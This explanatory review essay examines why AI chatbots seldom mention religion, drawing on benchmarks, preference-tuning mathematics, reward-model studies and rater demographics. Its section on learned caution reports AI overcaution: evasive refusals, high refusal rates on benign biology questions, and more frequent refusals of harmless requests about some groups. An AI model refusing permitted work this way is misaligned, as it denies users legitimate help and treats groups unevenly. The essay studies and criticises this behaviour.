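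The selection also complicates comparisons with later models. Some questions were probably selected partly by luck, because their raters happened to have unusually high expectations or the models happened to leave religion out that time. A new model could therefore score a little higher without being any more likely to mention religion. In the podcast interview, Wingate said he hadn't yet rerun the benchmark on models released since the study.

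The survey is a looser baseline than the percentages suggest. It asked people to imagine questions that come up "in conversation between two ordinary people", and it never mentioned AI. A friend who hears that your mother has died may well say something about God, particularly if the two of you go to the same church. People may expect something different from a therapist or a reference librarian, and a chatbot that knows nothing about the user is arguably closer to the librarian. (Wingate himself used the librarian comparison for the way he tested the models.)

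The instructions also introduced the questions as "ethical, moral or religious" and then listed three kinds of religious reference, so participants were already thinking about religion when they answered. The researchers didn't ask how much the same people expected answers to mention other subjects, such as philosophy or exercise. Doing so would have made it easier to tell how much of the result is about religion and how much is a general reluctance to rule anything out.

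The average rating was about 3, which the survey labelled "maybe". Someone who thinks an answer may mention religion won't be surprised if it doesn't. Wingate and colleagues don't explain how they turned the five-point ratings into percentages. If they counted "maybe" as expecting religion, the 59% finding is much weaker than it sounds.

The question "How old is the universe?" shows how loose the baseline can be. It had a human expectation score of 0.65, higher than a question about coping with a year of mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 replied that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and listed the measurements behind that figure. Wingate and colleagues present this as a silence because the answer leaves out creation narratives and the long debate between cosmology and religion. Many people who said religion might come up in such a conversation would probably still accept the number as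 a full answer.

Who is surveyed also affects the baseline. More religious participants expected more religion, but even non-religious ones gave moderate ratings, so the result doesn't depend only on the devout. The sample was entirely American, while many of the questions came from users elsewhere. People who ask chatbots for moral advice may also differ from the general public. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask*, suggests that religious people may seek such advice more often, partly because religious life gets them used to consulting clergy, scripture and other sources. If that is right, a survey of actual users would give a higher baseline than a survey of the public.

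The judge may have missed some mentions. One question, which scored 0.63 in the survey, asked what to do about a year of mistakes. GPT-5.4 advised the user to list the mistakes, apologise where possible and make rules for next year. It added that in serious cases it may help to talk to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". Wingate and colleagues print this answer, which scored 0, as an example of one with no religious content. But under their rule any mention of a religious leader counts, and the judge's instructions allow for a passing mention in a list of options, so "spiritual advisor" seems to qualify. One example can't show how often this happened, but it is one of only two answers the paper prints.

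The rule is also unclear about meditation. The researchers say that "prayer or meditation" earns full credit, but the judge's instructions include only prayer, repentance and the study of holy texts. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers complain that models suggest meditation instead of prayer. Many secular answers about stress recommend meditation, so whether it counts could noticeably change the score.

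Even with these problems, the true rate is probably low. If the judge missed one mention for every one it caught, the models would still have mentioned religion in only about 17% of their answers to questions where people, on average, thought it might come up. Checking a sample of answers by hand would allow a proper correction.

Asking each question only once affects comparisons between individual models more than the overall average, which rests on thousands of answers. Wingate and colleagues say informal experiments showed little change from one run to the next. But a model that mentions religion in 8% of 150 answers does so about 12 times, and a few more or fewer mentions would change its rank. In the interview, Wingate mentioned scores of 5%, 7% and 10%, and differences of that size between two models could easily be due to chance.

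### Grief or the meaning of life?

Wingate and colleagues say that models readily mention religion when answering abstract questions about death, truth and the meaning of life, but rarely when answering questions about grief, marriage, addiction or family conflict, where people rely on it most. If they are right, models treat religion as a subject to study rather than a source of practical help.

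Their results don't clearly support this. According to the results section, models scored higher on grief and happiness, and lower on ethics and on meaning and purpose. But according to the discussion section, scores were highest for death, truth and moral theory, and grief and happiness were among the lowest. Axios' figures match the results section, with grief at 16%, the top of the published range.

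The two sections may describe different sets of questions. The category names in the discussion don't match the nine themes of the final benchmark, and they may come from the original pool of 343. Selecting questions for the benchmark could then have produced the contradiction. If models often mentioned religion when asked what happens after death, those questions would have shown little mismatch, and the researchers would have dropped many of them. The remaining existential questions would be the ones where models left religion out, which would make the whole category look worse. This is only a guess, but it would mean that the claim about practical questions holds for the original pool but not for the published benchmark.

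The small number of questions adds to the uncertainty. The grief theme has only ten, so a single question that led nearly every model to mention religion would raise the theme's score by almost ten percentage points. One example question from that theme is about how to support a mother who has lost her child. A few questions like this could plausibly account for most of the mentions.

The claim is still worth testing because it closely matches what the hypothesis about routine standards predicts. A model that follows a conventional standard of good advice could easily discuss the afterlife in a philosophical answer but might not suggest prayer as a practical step. A proper test would need many more questions of each kind, chosen without looking at how the models answered them.

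### When the user brings religion up

Models regularly discuss religion when people ask about it. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT gets about 70 million requests about religion each week, according to The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). In the year to September 2026, about 45% of these requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts, and another 16 million were about practices and holidays. Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan, and those about Christianity rose around Easter. About half of the requests about Christianity concerned Bible passages, as Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026) also notes.

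These figures are weak evidence about omissions, because the users had already chosen the subject. The AllFaith filter deliberately excluded such questions. But the figures suggest that the benchmark's idea of religion may be narrow, since Islam is the largest subject of religious requests to ChatGPT and no Muslim group is among the benchmark's sources. OpenAI's categories also have gaps. The five named religions add up to 86%, and Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, points out that the company does not make clear how it recognises and counts requests about minority faiths such as modern Paganism.

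Models can also leave out religious knowledge until a user asks for a religious answer. *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026), the French edition of the AI Christian Benchmark, tested 46 models on theology, ethics, knowledge of the Bible and emotional attachment to users. The benchmark is from the Keller Center for Cultural Apologetics, part of the Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network. The researchers asked the ethics questions in two versions. One asked whether adultery is wrong if your spouse fully agrees to it, and the other asked whether it is wrong "in Christianity". The average score was 2.3 out of 5 without the extra words and 3.9 with them.

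The models had clearly learned more about Christian ethics than their first answers showed. They also scored higher than humans on multiple-choice questions about the Bible, so a lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for omissions, at least for Christianity. On this evidence, the models are fairly steerable towards Christian ethics, meaning that they can adopt that perspective on request.

The rise in scores doesn't show that anything was wrong with the default answers. Adding "in Christianity" changes the question from whether adultery is wrong to what Christians teach about it, and any well-informed model should then give a more Christian answer. The score also measures agreement with Christian ethics rather than how often a model mentions religion, so a model that explained the Christian view and then disagreed with it could score badly without omitting anything. Graham and Noble say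 they don't expect secular companies to give Christian answers unless a user asks for them.

They also found that most of the AI platforms they tested don't encourage users to go to church by default. This is closer to AllFaith's finding and gives it some support from a separate team with its own questions, although this team also has a religious interest in the result.

The Economist instead compared OpenAI's models with survey respondents and found the models more secular than respondents in any country. That fits a secular default, but a model's general outlook may not match how often it mentions religion, just as an atheist may still suggest that a friend call a priest.

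Once religion comes up, models don't treat every faith alike. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), which shared its funders and several authors with AllFaith, looked at advice about conversion. A simulated user had belonged to one religion all their life, now felt drawn to another, and wanted the model's thoughts. The 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, gave 182 possible pairings (14 × 13), so the researchers could compare a Catholic drawn to Buddhism with a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism. They put all 182 to 20 models and had GPT-5.4 score the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging).

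For each religion *r* they calculated *J*<sub>*r*</sub>, the average score when the user wanted to join it, and *L*<sub>*r*</sub>, the average when the user wanted to leave it. The difference, *J*<sub>*r*</sub> − *L*<sub>*r*</sub>, is positive if the models' responses are warmer about joining than leaving. A model that treated every conversion the same way, whether cautiously or enthusiastically, would get zero for every religion.

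No model scored zero throughout. On average, models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage joining were 67% lower for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage leaving were 58% higher. No model openly campaigned for a religion. The differences were mostly in tone and in which advantages or warnings the answer emphasised, and they persisted when the researchers reworded the question.

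This study checked its judge, GPT-5.4, more carefully than AllFaith did. Six people from the research group scored 28 answers themselves, and GPT-5.4 was within one point of the human consensus in 88% of the comparisons. But the judge and the human raters differed by 0.8 of a point on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recommended blending two faiths. The paper contradicts itself about the direction of this gap, saying first that the judge found these answers more encouraging than people did and then the opposite. The gap is large enough to matter for that model's score but not for the average of all 20.

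The averages also hide disagreements between models. Buddhism looks evenly treated overall only because some models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, favoured it while others, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, disfavoured it. Uneven treatment isn't necessarily unfair. Some religions demand more of their members, and some don't seek converts, so a thoughtful friend might also be more cautious about some moves than others. Israelsen and colleagues decline to say whether the differences amount to bias, but Wingate called them "essentially a form of bias" in the podcast interview.

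Atheism's low score in the conversion study suggests that a preference for unbelief doesn't explain why models left religion out in AllFaith. Models with that preference should have been keen on users who wanted to become atheists, but they were fairly supportive of people moving in either direction, and somewhat more supportive of those leaving atheism. The conversion study also shows that mention rate is a poor measure of fairness. Grok 4.20 stood out for mentioning religion in AllFaith, yet it treated the different religions least evenly.

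### What could explain the silence?

The researchers have given different explanations for why Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came first. The AllFaith paper suggests that it picked up the habit of bringing up religion from posts on the social network X, where religion is often debated. In the interview, Wingate guessed that Grok had trained on much the same text as other models and that the difference arose in post-training. Perhaps xAI did less to discourage religious content, which would imply that other companies had suppressed it. Wingate stressed that there was no evidence of this, and thought it more likely that nobody knows the cause and that another model could just as easily have come first.

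Two details suggest that X isn't the whole explanation. Wingate said Chinese models and models with downloadable weights behaved "a little bit more like Grok", and most of those come from companies with no special access to X. The benchmark also included a second xAI model, Grok 4.3, which the paper doesn't single out, even though it presumably shared a good deal of training data with the other Grok model.

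Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies' models should behave, so these documents offer few clues about why models leave religion out. The researchers suggest that nobody planned the omission, and that it arose perhaps because training and safety policies favour secular, therapeutic or procedural advice. That is plausible, but it combines the caution hypothesis with the one about routine standards. In the interview, Wingate leaned towards routine standards and wondered whether models simply don't treat religion as a practical way to cope with life's problems.

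Developers may also worry about favouring one faith. Chloe Lubinski, who leads Anthropic's research on "wisdom traditions", told The Economist that the company is careful not to align its model with any single tradition. A model could follow that principle by mentioning several traditions or none, and mentioning none is easier. The conversion results give developers some reason to be nervous about mentioning several.

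Israelsen and colleagues make the most specific argument for post-training. In their data, the choice of religions accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores, differences between models for another 15%, and differences in how particular models treated particular religions for a further 21%. They think such large differences between models are unlikely to come from pretraining alone. But developers don't all filter and mix their pretraining data in the same way, so the argument is suggestive at best.

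Wingate's guess about Jehovah's Witnesses gives pretraining a larger role. Early language models were often hostile to Muslims. Israelsen and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which 66% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims involved violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions. Companies then worked to fix the problem. Wingate suspects that models also absorbed a lot of online criticism of Jehovah's Witnesses, and that nobody checked for it. If so, models learn the attitude in pretraining, and post-training removes only what somebody has thought to test for. A failure to mention religion might persist for the same reason, since testers are much more likely to notice an insult than a missing suggestion.

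Neither study can separate these possibilities, because both tested only models that had already been through post-training. A low mention rate could have existed before post-training or appeared during it. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version would show which, and outside researchers can do this for some models. Meta has released both versions of Llama 4 Scout, one of the 27 models in AllFaith.

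## Can harmlessness tuning suppress a topic nobody told it to avoid?

In principle, harmlessness tuning can suppress a topic without anyone writing a rule against it. If raters slightly prefer answers that don't mention religion, for example, preference tuning can turn that slight preference into near silence on the subject. Researchers have produced this kind of exaggeration in controlled experiments on opinions. However, widely used preference data seems to change models' opinions much less than it could in theory, and hardly anyone has counted how often a model mentions a subject before and after tuning.

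### From a slight dislike to near silence

Preference tuning usually starts with people comparing answers. Given a question about forgiving an affair, a rater might slightly prefer an answer that suggests only a counsellor to one that suggests talking to a priest. She may have nothing against religion but find the answer without the priest a little more professional, or safer for a stranger whose beliefs she doesn't know.

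Developers then train a reward model to give every answer a single number, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer raters will choose. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, if one answer scores *d* points higher than another, raters should choose it with probability 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *e* is about 2.718. Equal scores mean an even split. A gap of 0.5 means raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 62% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%.

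Next, training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If developers pursued high scores without limit, the model could produce strange text that exploits flaws in the reward model, so they subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's answers move away from the ones it gave before tuning. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the same goal but trains directly on the raters' choices, without a separate reward model.

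Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for a model that strikes the best possible balance between reward and penalty:

*p*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *p*<sub>base</sub>(*y* | *x*) × exp(*β* × *r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*(*x*)

Here *x* is the user's question, *y* is one possible answer, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is that answer's reward score. The model gives the answer with probability *p*<sub>base</sub> before tuning and *p*<sub>new</sub> afterwards. The number *β* sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers, with a larger *β* meaning a weaker penalty. (Some papers use *β* for the reciprocal, so a larger value means a stronger penalty.) *Z*(*x*) is the sum of *p*<sub>base</sub> × exp(*β* × *r*) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An answer's new probability is therefore proportional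 to its old probability times exp(*β* × reward).

Suppose a model mentions religion in 30% of its answers to a set of personal questions, and those answers all score 0.5 lower than the others. The odds of a mention start at 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Tuning multiplies these odds by exp(−0.5*β*). If *β* is 1, this factor is 0.61, which lowers the odds to 0.26 and the mention rate to about 21%.

| *β* | Tuning multiplies the odds of a mention by | Mention rate |
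|---|---|---|
| 0 (no tuning) | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 5.5% |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.8% |

With *β* at 8, the model mentions religion in fewer than 1% of its answers, even though raters would choose the religious answer in about 38% of comparisons. A manager reading the ratings would see only a mild preference against religious answers.

Raters might mark down religious answers because they fear causing offence or because they prefer professional-sounding advice. Either reason would have the same effect on tuning if it lowered the scores by the same amount. Showing that tuning had amplified a dislike of religious answers therefore wouldn't settle whether the caution hypothesis or the routine-standards hypothesis was right.

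The example depends on all the religious answers scoring 0.5 lower than the secular ones. Suppose instead that half of them are thoughtful and score 0.5 higher than the secular answers, while the other half preach and score 1.5 lower. The average gap is still 0.5, but with *β* at 4 the mention rate rises to about 61%, because tuning makes the thoughtful religious answers more likely and nearly eliminates the preachy ones. A lower average score isn't enough to guarantee silence, so Dierking and colleagues' general result assumes that every answer from the favoured perspective outscores every answer from the other.

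The values of *β* are only illustrative too, because their effect depends on the scale of the reward scores. Dierking and colleagues used values from 5 to 1,000 with one training method and from 0.5 to 20 with another, and they warn against comparing values across methods. Real training may also stop well short of the ideal balance.

Wingate and colleagues found an average of about 8% in finished models, but they didn't measure the rate before tuning, so the figure doesn't show that any of this happened.

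### Training models towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested the effect on real models by training them to favour one side of a disagreement. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values. One question is about how firmly to settle holiday plans in advance, which depends on how comfortable someone is with uncertainty. Others set individual choice against duty to the group, or enjoyment against restraint. The researchers trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour each side of six such contrasts. They then tested the copies on questions left out of the training data, including every question about work or family.

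The result was "default collapse", the concentration of a model's unprompted answers on one perspective. Copies that learned from example answers chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions after a small part of their first pass through the data, even when the original model had leaned the other way. The effect carried over to the topics of work and family, and to answers the models wrote in their own words. DPO and reinforcement learning from a reward model also produced the effect.

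The models also became harder to steer. When the researchers told them to answer from the opposing side, the models gave the trained side's answer more often as training went on or when the penalty was weaker. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option in a multiple-choice question could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened that ability too.

A model that doesn't follow such an instruction may be refusing, or it may no longer be able to identify what the other side would say. To test this, the researchers showed the models two answers and asked which one expressed a given perspective. The models' accuracy often fell at about the same rate as their steerability, and refusals explained only a small share of the failures. When the researchers retrained Llama only on these recognition questions, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero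 to over 90%, while the model's default answers mostly stayed on the trained side. The researchers don't claim to have shown that lost recognition causes lost steerability, and because the two tests use similar wording, some of the recovery may come from training on a closely related task.

The multiple-choice results have another weakness. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the letters A and B. In most of the reinforcement learning set-ups, the two letters together ended up with less than 40% of the probability, so part of the apparent loss may come from models getting worse at the test format. The written answers avoid this problem and show the same general pattern.

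This recovery suggests that a developer could restore a model's ability to give religious advice on request without changing how rarely it offers such advice unprompted. (Dierking and colleagues propose a separate method, stance-distribution matching, for controlling the defaults.) Released models already seem closer to that combination than to the heavily trained models in the experiment. *FaithfulBench* (2026) scored how far five models' advice upheld various traditions. For Roman Catholicism, the average was −0.02 when the user didn't state a faith, 0.36 when the user identified as Catholic, and 0.74 when the model also received guidance to follow that faith. The Protestant scores rose similarly, from 0.05 to 0.58 to 0.82.

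These scores measure agreement with a tradition rather than mentions of it, but they are hard to reconcile with a severe loss of steerability. Dierking and colleagues say that their setup isn't meant to describe commercial models, whose training combines many aims. They also cite Sorensen and colleagues, who found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad range of tasks, so some loss probably occurs in practice.

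### When opinions are only somewhat lopsided

Real raters seldom all agree. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, examined what models learn from a mixture of views. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers. Of these questions, 200 divided people by political party, 156 by education and 104 by religion. They then built training sets in which one group's answer appeared from 0% to 100% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points.

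They then trained three base models on each mixture. Every model first learned from example answers. Some then went through DPO, some through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and some through both. In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same question and learns from how their scores compare.

All the models exaggerated the training data's imbalance when asked reworded versions of questions it had covered. For example, if 70% of the training answers came from one group, the model sided with that group on more than 70% of the questions where it agreed with either group. The exaggeration also appeared in the full spread of probabilities, so it wasn't just an effect of counting each model's single most likely answer. It persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary task data and when they started from instruction-tuned models.

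The models leaned the same way on questions the training data hadn't covered, but less strongly. Pushing the mixture beyond about 70–30 had little further effect on these questions. If the same holds for omissions, raters who mark down religious answers about marriage may also reduce the religious content of answers about grief, though by a smaller amount.

Models that reasoned before answering still picked up the leaning in the data, but they stayed close to the original proportions instead of exaggerating them. Many current models reason before they answer, so the steep falls in the invented example may overstate the effect on them.

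A preference can be hard to remove once a model has learned it. Liu, Xu and colleagues retrained 11 versions of Llama whose opinions ranged from Democratic-leaning to Republican-leaning. A second round of training on example answers, split roughly evenly between the two sides, brought every version back to balance. With DPO, an even split left them close to where they had started, and the most extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture restored balance. A developer who found that raters had marked down religious answers might therefore have to do more than collect a fairer set of comparisons.

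Preferences also passed from one model to another. The researchers had Llama models with known leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including one of mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on those answers. Although the questions didn't ask for opinions, the smaller models moved towards their teachers' views, and the effect was strongest for teachers trained on the religion questions. If omissions spread in the same way, a developer who trains a model on answers from another company's model, even answers to mathematics problems, could end up with a model that avoids the same topics.

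That remains a guess, because this study and Dierking and colleagues' both measured which side a model took on questions it was asked. A model that consistently gives one religious group's answer to a survey question may be biased, but it hasn't left out the subject.

### What ordinary preference data does

Both experiments used training data built to favour a side. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested data that developers commonly use. They trained versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 and, at regular points during training, asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed, and its classifications matched human judgement 92% of the time in a sample of 100.

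Training a small Llama model on example answers from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied many of the AllFaith questions, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers, made it more supportive of immigration. In both cases the model moved toward the most common stance in its examples, as about 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions.

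Preference tuning then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues used two sets of comparisons, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF bears most directly on harmlessness tuning because it contains the comparisons used in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The models' opinions on abortion stayed roughly where the example answers had put them. The researchers found that the chosen and rejected answers in both sets mostly expressed similar opinions and differed in length, tone and style. In terms of the formula, the reward gap between opinions was close to zero, so strong tuning had little to amplify.

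To test this explanation, they built 9,453 pairs of answers with clearly opposed opinions. DPO now raised support for immigration by 53 percentage points in a model that already leaned that way. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, still barely moved it, apparently because the penalty kept the model near its starting point. So preference data with a clear lean can change a model a great deal, but the outcome depends on the training method.

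Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of the ordinary data as minimal, which slightly understates it. UltraFeedback raised supportive answers on climate change by 20 percentage points with PPO and by 27 with another method. Neutral answers also became less common in all nine combinations of topic and method that they tabulate for UltraFeedback, by between 5 and 24 points. One would expect the opposite if preference tuning always made models more cautious.

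Learning from example answers had strong effects in all three studies, so they agree more than they first appear to. Bhatia and colleagues also cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini. A model's silence about religion may therefore be more likely to come from example answers than from raters' comparisons. If the people or models that write the examples never suggest prayer, a new model can learn not to suggest it before any rater sees its answers.

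Still, two answers can express similar opinions but cover different subjects. Both may take a neutral view of abortion, for example, while only one mentions what the Catholic Church teaches. If raters slightly favoured the answer that doesn't mention the Church, Bhatia and colleagues' measure wouldn't detect that preference. Researchers could check for it by comparing how often the chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF, a public dataset, mention religion.

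### What reward models mark down

Researchers can also look for a penalty in the reward models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, used ten publicly available reward models to score one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every word and fragment in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 to 256,000 items. "Love" and "freedom" scored high. The lowest scores went to words for violence, slurs and fragments of computer code, but also to some names for groups of people, including "blacks" in one model and "homosexuals" in another.

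The researchers then compared the scores with the choices of 12,515 users of a website where people rank things from Wikipedia. The users ranked "Black people" about 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. When the researchers searched for the short answers that one reward model scored lowest, the results included "Jews" for both the question about the greatest thing and the one about the worst.

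Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may be responsible. Raters tend to reject hateful answers, and hateful answers often name a group. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to mark down the group's name as well as the hatred, an effect the researchers call "linguistic erasure". A model might learn to avoid a whole subject in almost exactly the same way, even though nobody wanted it to. This could happen with religion if a large share of the religious material that raters see comes from bigots and extremists.

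The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive. The researchers didn't trace the low scores to particular training examples, and one-word answers are an odd test. "Jews" would be an antisemitic answer to a question about the worst thing ever, so a developer should want it to score low. The lowest-scoring answers in the search also mixed the word with scraps of code. These results don't show how a reward model would score a page of marriage advice with a sentence about prayer in it. The invented example assumed that score would be 0.5 lower.

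They also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. In some of the models, this held even after allowing for the words' emotional tone. They think this may help explain why chatbots' answers are often generic. The finding would also fit the hypothesis about routine standards, since a reward model that gives higher scores to familiar wording could also give higher scores to familiar advice.

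### Learned caution and refusals

Refusals are easier to count than omissions, and they give clearer evidence that caution can spread further than developers want. Early harmlessness training rewarded evasive answers, because raters often favoured a polite refusal when a request looked harmful. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) shows one such model answering the question "Why are prisons full of Black and Brown people?" with "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content." A model trained with a newer method, using written principles and AI feedback, instead discussed racial disparities in the justice system. Anthropic found the newer model about as harmless and much less evasive.

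Excessive refusal has continued, but it varies enormously between models. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign questions about biological research 91.7% of the time, though there were only 12 such questions, each asked five times. Across the full set of questions, which included borderline ones, Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused 0.6% of the time and DeepSeek R1 never refused. One alternative wording raised Nova Pro's refusal rate to 86.7%. However, developers deliberately apply strict safeguards to biology, so these refusals look like the result of a policy applied too broadly rather than caution that arose without one.

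Cases where a model refuses questions about one group more often than another are more relevant here, since developers probably didn't ask for the difference. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three models about everyday dealings with Americans and North Koreans who had, or had recovered from, a mental health condition. For questions about how the model would feel, such as about renting a room to the person, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. For questions about what should be done, such as whether to help with housing, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models, Gemma 3 and Mistral, refused none, so post-training doesn't inevitably cause this.

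Many bias tests would miss the difference, because researchers often throw out refusals before they score the answers. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back in and found that most scoring tools rated a polite refusal as free of bias. Including refusals generally made the models look fairer to North Koreans. One word list seemed to detect the problem only because it contained "can", which it matched in "I can't".

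Religious identity can have a similar effect. Kashif and colleagues cite Chehbouni and colleagues, who found that Llama 2 refused harmless requests far more often when they included names associated with Muslims than names associated with white people. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identified 706 prompts that a model completed or declined depending on the user's stated identity, with a large difference between Black and white users. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines excessive refusal by religion, race, gender and disability, and argues that overall toxicity scores hide gaps between groups.

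The most detailed comparison of religions covers requests that a model should refuse. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for hateful requests and filled in the names of different groups. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are now old models. Each model refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Christians and atheists were always among the three groups with the lowest refusal rates. These differences could come from training data in which hatred of Jews and Muslims was a common example of harm.

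*FaithfulBench* gives little support to the idea that models avoid whichever religion they have learned to protect most. If the same caution made models leave religion out of ordinary advice, we might expect them to avoid Judaism and Islam most and Christianity less. When users didn't state a faith, the models' advice fitted Buddhism best, at 0.49, and Judaism scored 0.17, above the Christian traditions, which scored between −0.02 and 0.09. The comparison is loose, because the benchmark measures agreement and its results don't cover Islam.

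### Mentions before and after tuning

The nearest thing to a before-and-after count of religious mentions is a count of other words. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) put introspective questions to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. "Meaning," "existence" and "philosophy" each appeared in fewer than 9% of the base model's answers. In the tuned model's answers, they appeared in 25%, 27% and 34%, respectively.

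In this case, post-training seems to have made a model more likely to bring up large questions about life. Some of the increase may come from a difference in format, because the base model couldn't handle the chat format and received its questions as plain text. The questions also invited introspection, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone asked about a failing marriage.

In its 2022 harmlessness paper, Anthropic compared the tone of models' writing about religion before and after tuning. Tuned models wrote much more positively about all religious and racial groups, but it was harder to tell whether the differences between groups had changed. A model could easily become more polite about Muslims and also mention them less often, which a measure of tone would not detect.

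Tuning can push models in opposite directions. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) gave models situations in which a local custom conflicted with a personal preference, such as a guest at a communal Ethiopian meal who would rather have a separate portion. The tuned version of Llama was much more willing than its base model to put the preference first, and Qwen moved slightly the same way. DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the custom. So a finding about religion in one company's model might not hold for another's.

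Models from different companies share some behaviour on religion, though. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) found that six models from five developers apply different standards to spiritual and scientific testimony, so one company's training recipe can't explain the pattern. The paper suggests that developers may have trained models to respect religious beliefs and avoid ruling on them, but that the models could also have picked up the distinction from ordinary text. It calls for comparing base and tuned versions of the same models to separate the two explanations.

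## Does it matter who rates the answers?

The judging hypothesis is appealing mainly because the best-documented annotator pool is far less religious than the countries its members live in. The evidence that this affects models is much weaker. Raters' backgrounds clearly matter for some answers but make only a small difference on average, and even devout raters would change little if they rarely saw an answer that mentioned religion.

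### Who the raters are

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to collect ratings from a wider range of people than earlier datasets had. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The participants filled in a survey about themselves, and most then chatted with some of 21 language models and rated the answers. They were born in 75 countries, but 851 (57%) had no religious affiliation. Another 487 were Christian, 42 Jewish, 31 Muslim, 12 Buddhist, 5 Hindu and 3 Sikh, and 59 preferred not to say.

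Even these figures may overstate the number of believers. Participants described their religion in their own words, and the researchers sorted the 137 different answers into categories. They generally counted anyone who mentioned a religion as belonging to it, so an atheist who identified as culturally Jewish would count as Jewish.

For comparison, roughly three in ten American adults have no religious affiliation, according to Pew Research Center's surveys, and about 38% of the British public have none. PRISM had 386 participants living in the United States and 340 in the United Kingdom. If these two groups had matched their countries, about 245 of them would have had no affiliation. The total could then reach 851 only if 78% of the other participants also had none. That is very unlikely in a group that included 86 people living in South Africa, 67 in Mexico and 61 in Israel. Differently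 worded surveys can get quite different results, but wording alone probably can't account for so large a gap.

The recruitment method probably explains some of it. Participants had to speak fluent English and already belong to Prolific, and none reported living in a country with a Muslim or Hindu majority. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample still leans white, educated and Western.

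AI companies have published less about their raters. Kirk and colleagues compiled the details from five early projects, including Sparrow, a chatbot from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind).

| Project | People who gave details | Where they lived |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, text summaries | 21 | 60% United States, 7% United Kingdom, 7% Philippines, 27% elsewhere |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 | 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 17% United States, 39% elsewhere |
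| Anthropic, helpful and harmless assistant | 28 | All in the United States |
| Anthropic, attempts to provoke harmful answers | 115 | All in the United States |
| DeepMind, Sparrow | 533 | All in the United Kingdom |

The comparison covers gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity and education, but not religion. It includes sexual orientation even though PRISM didn't collect data on it, so it would probably have included religion too if any of the five projects had published figures on it. The companies apparently either didn't ask their raters about religion or didn't report the answers.

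Some of these pools were also too small to represent minority faiths. The 28 people in Anthropic's first row supplied more than 80% of the feedback for that project. If a faith makes up 2% of a population, a random sample of 28 people has about a 57% chance of including none of its members (0.98^28).

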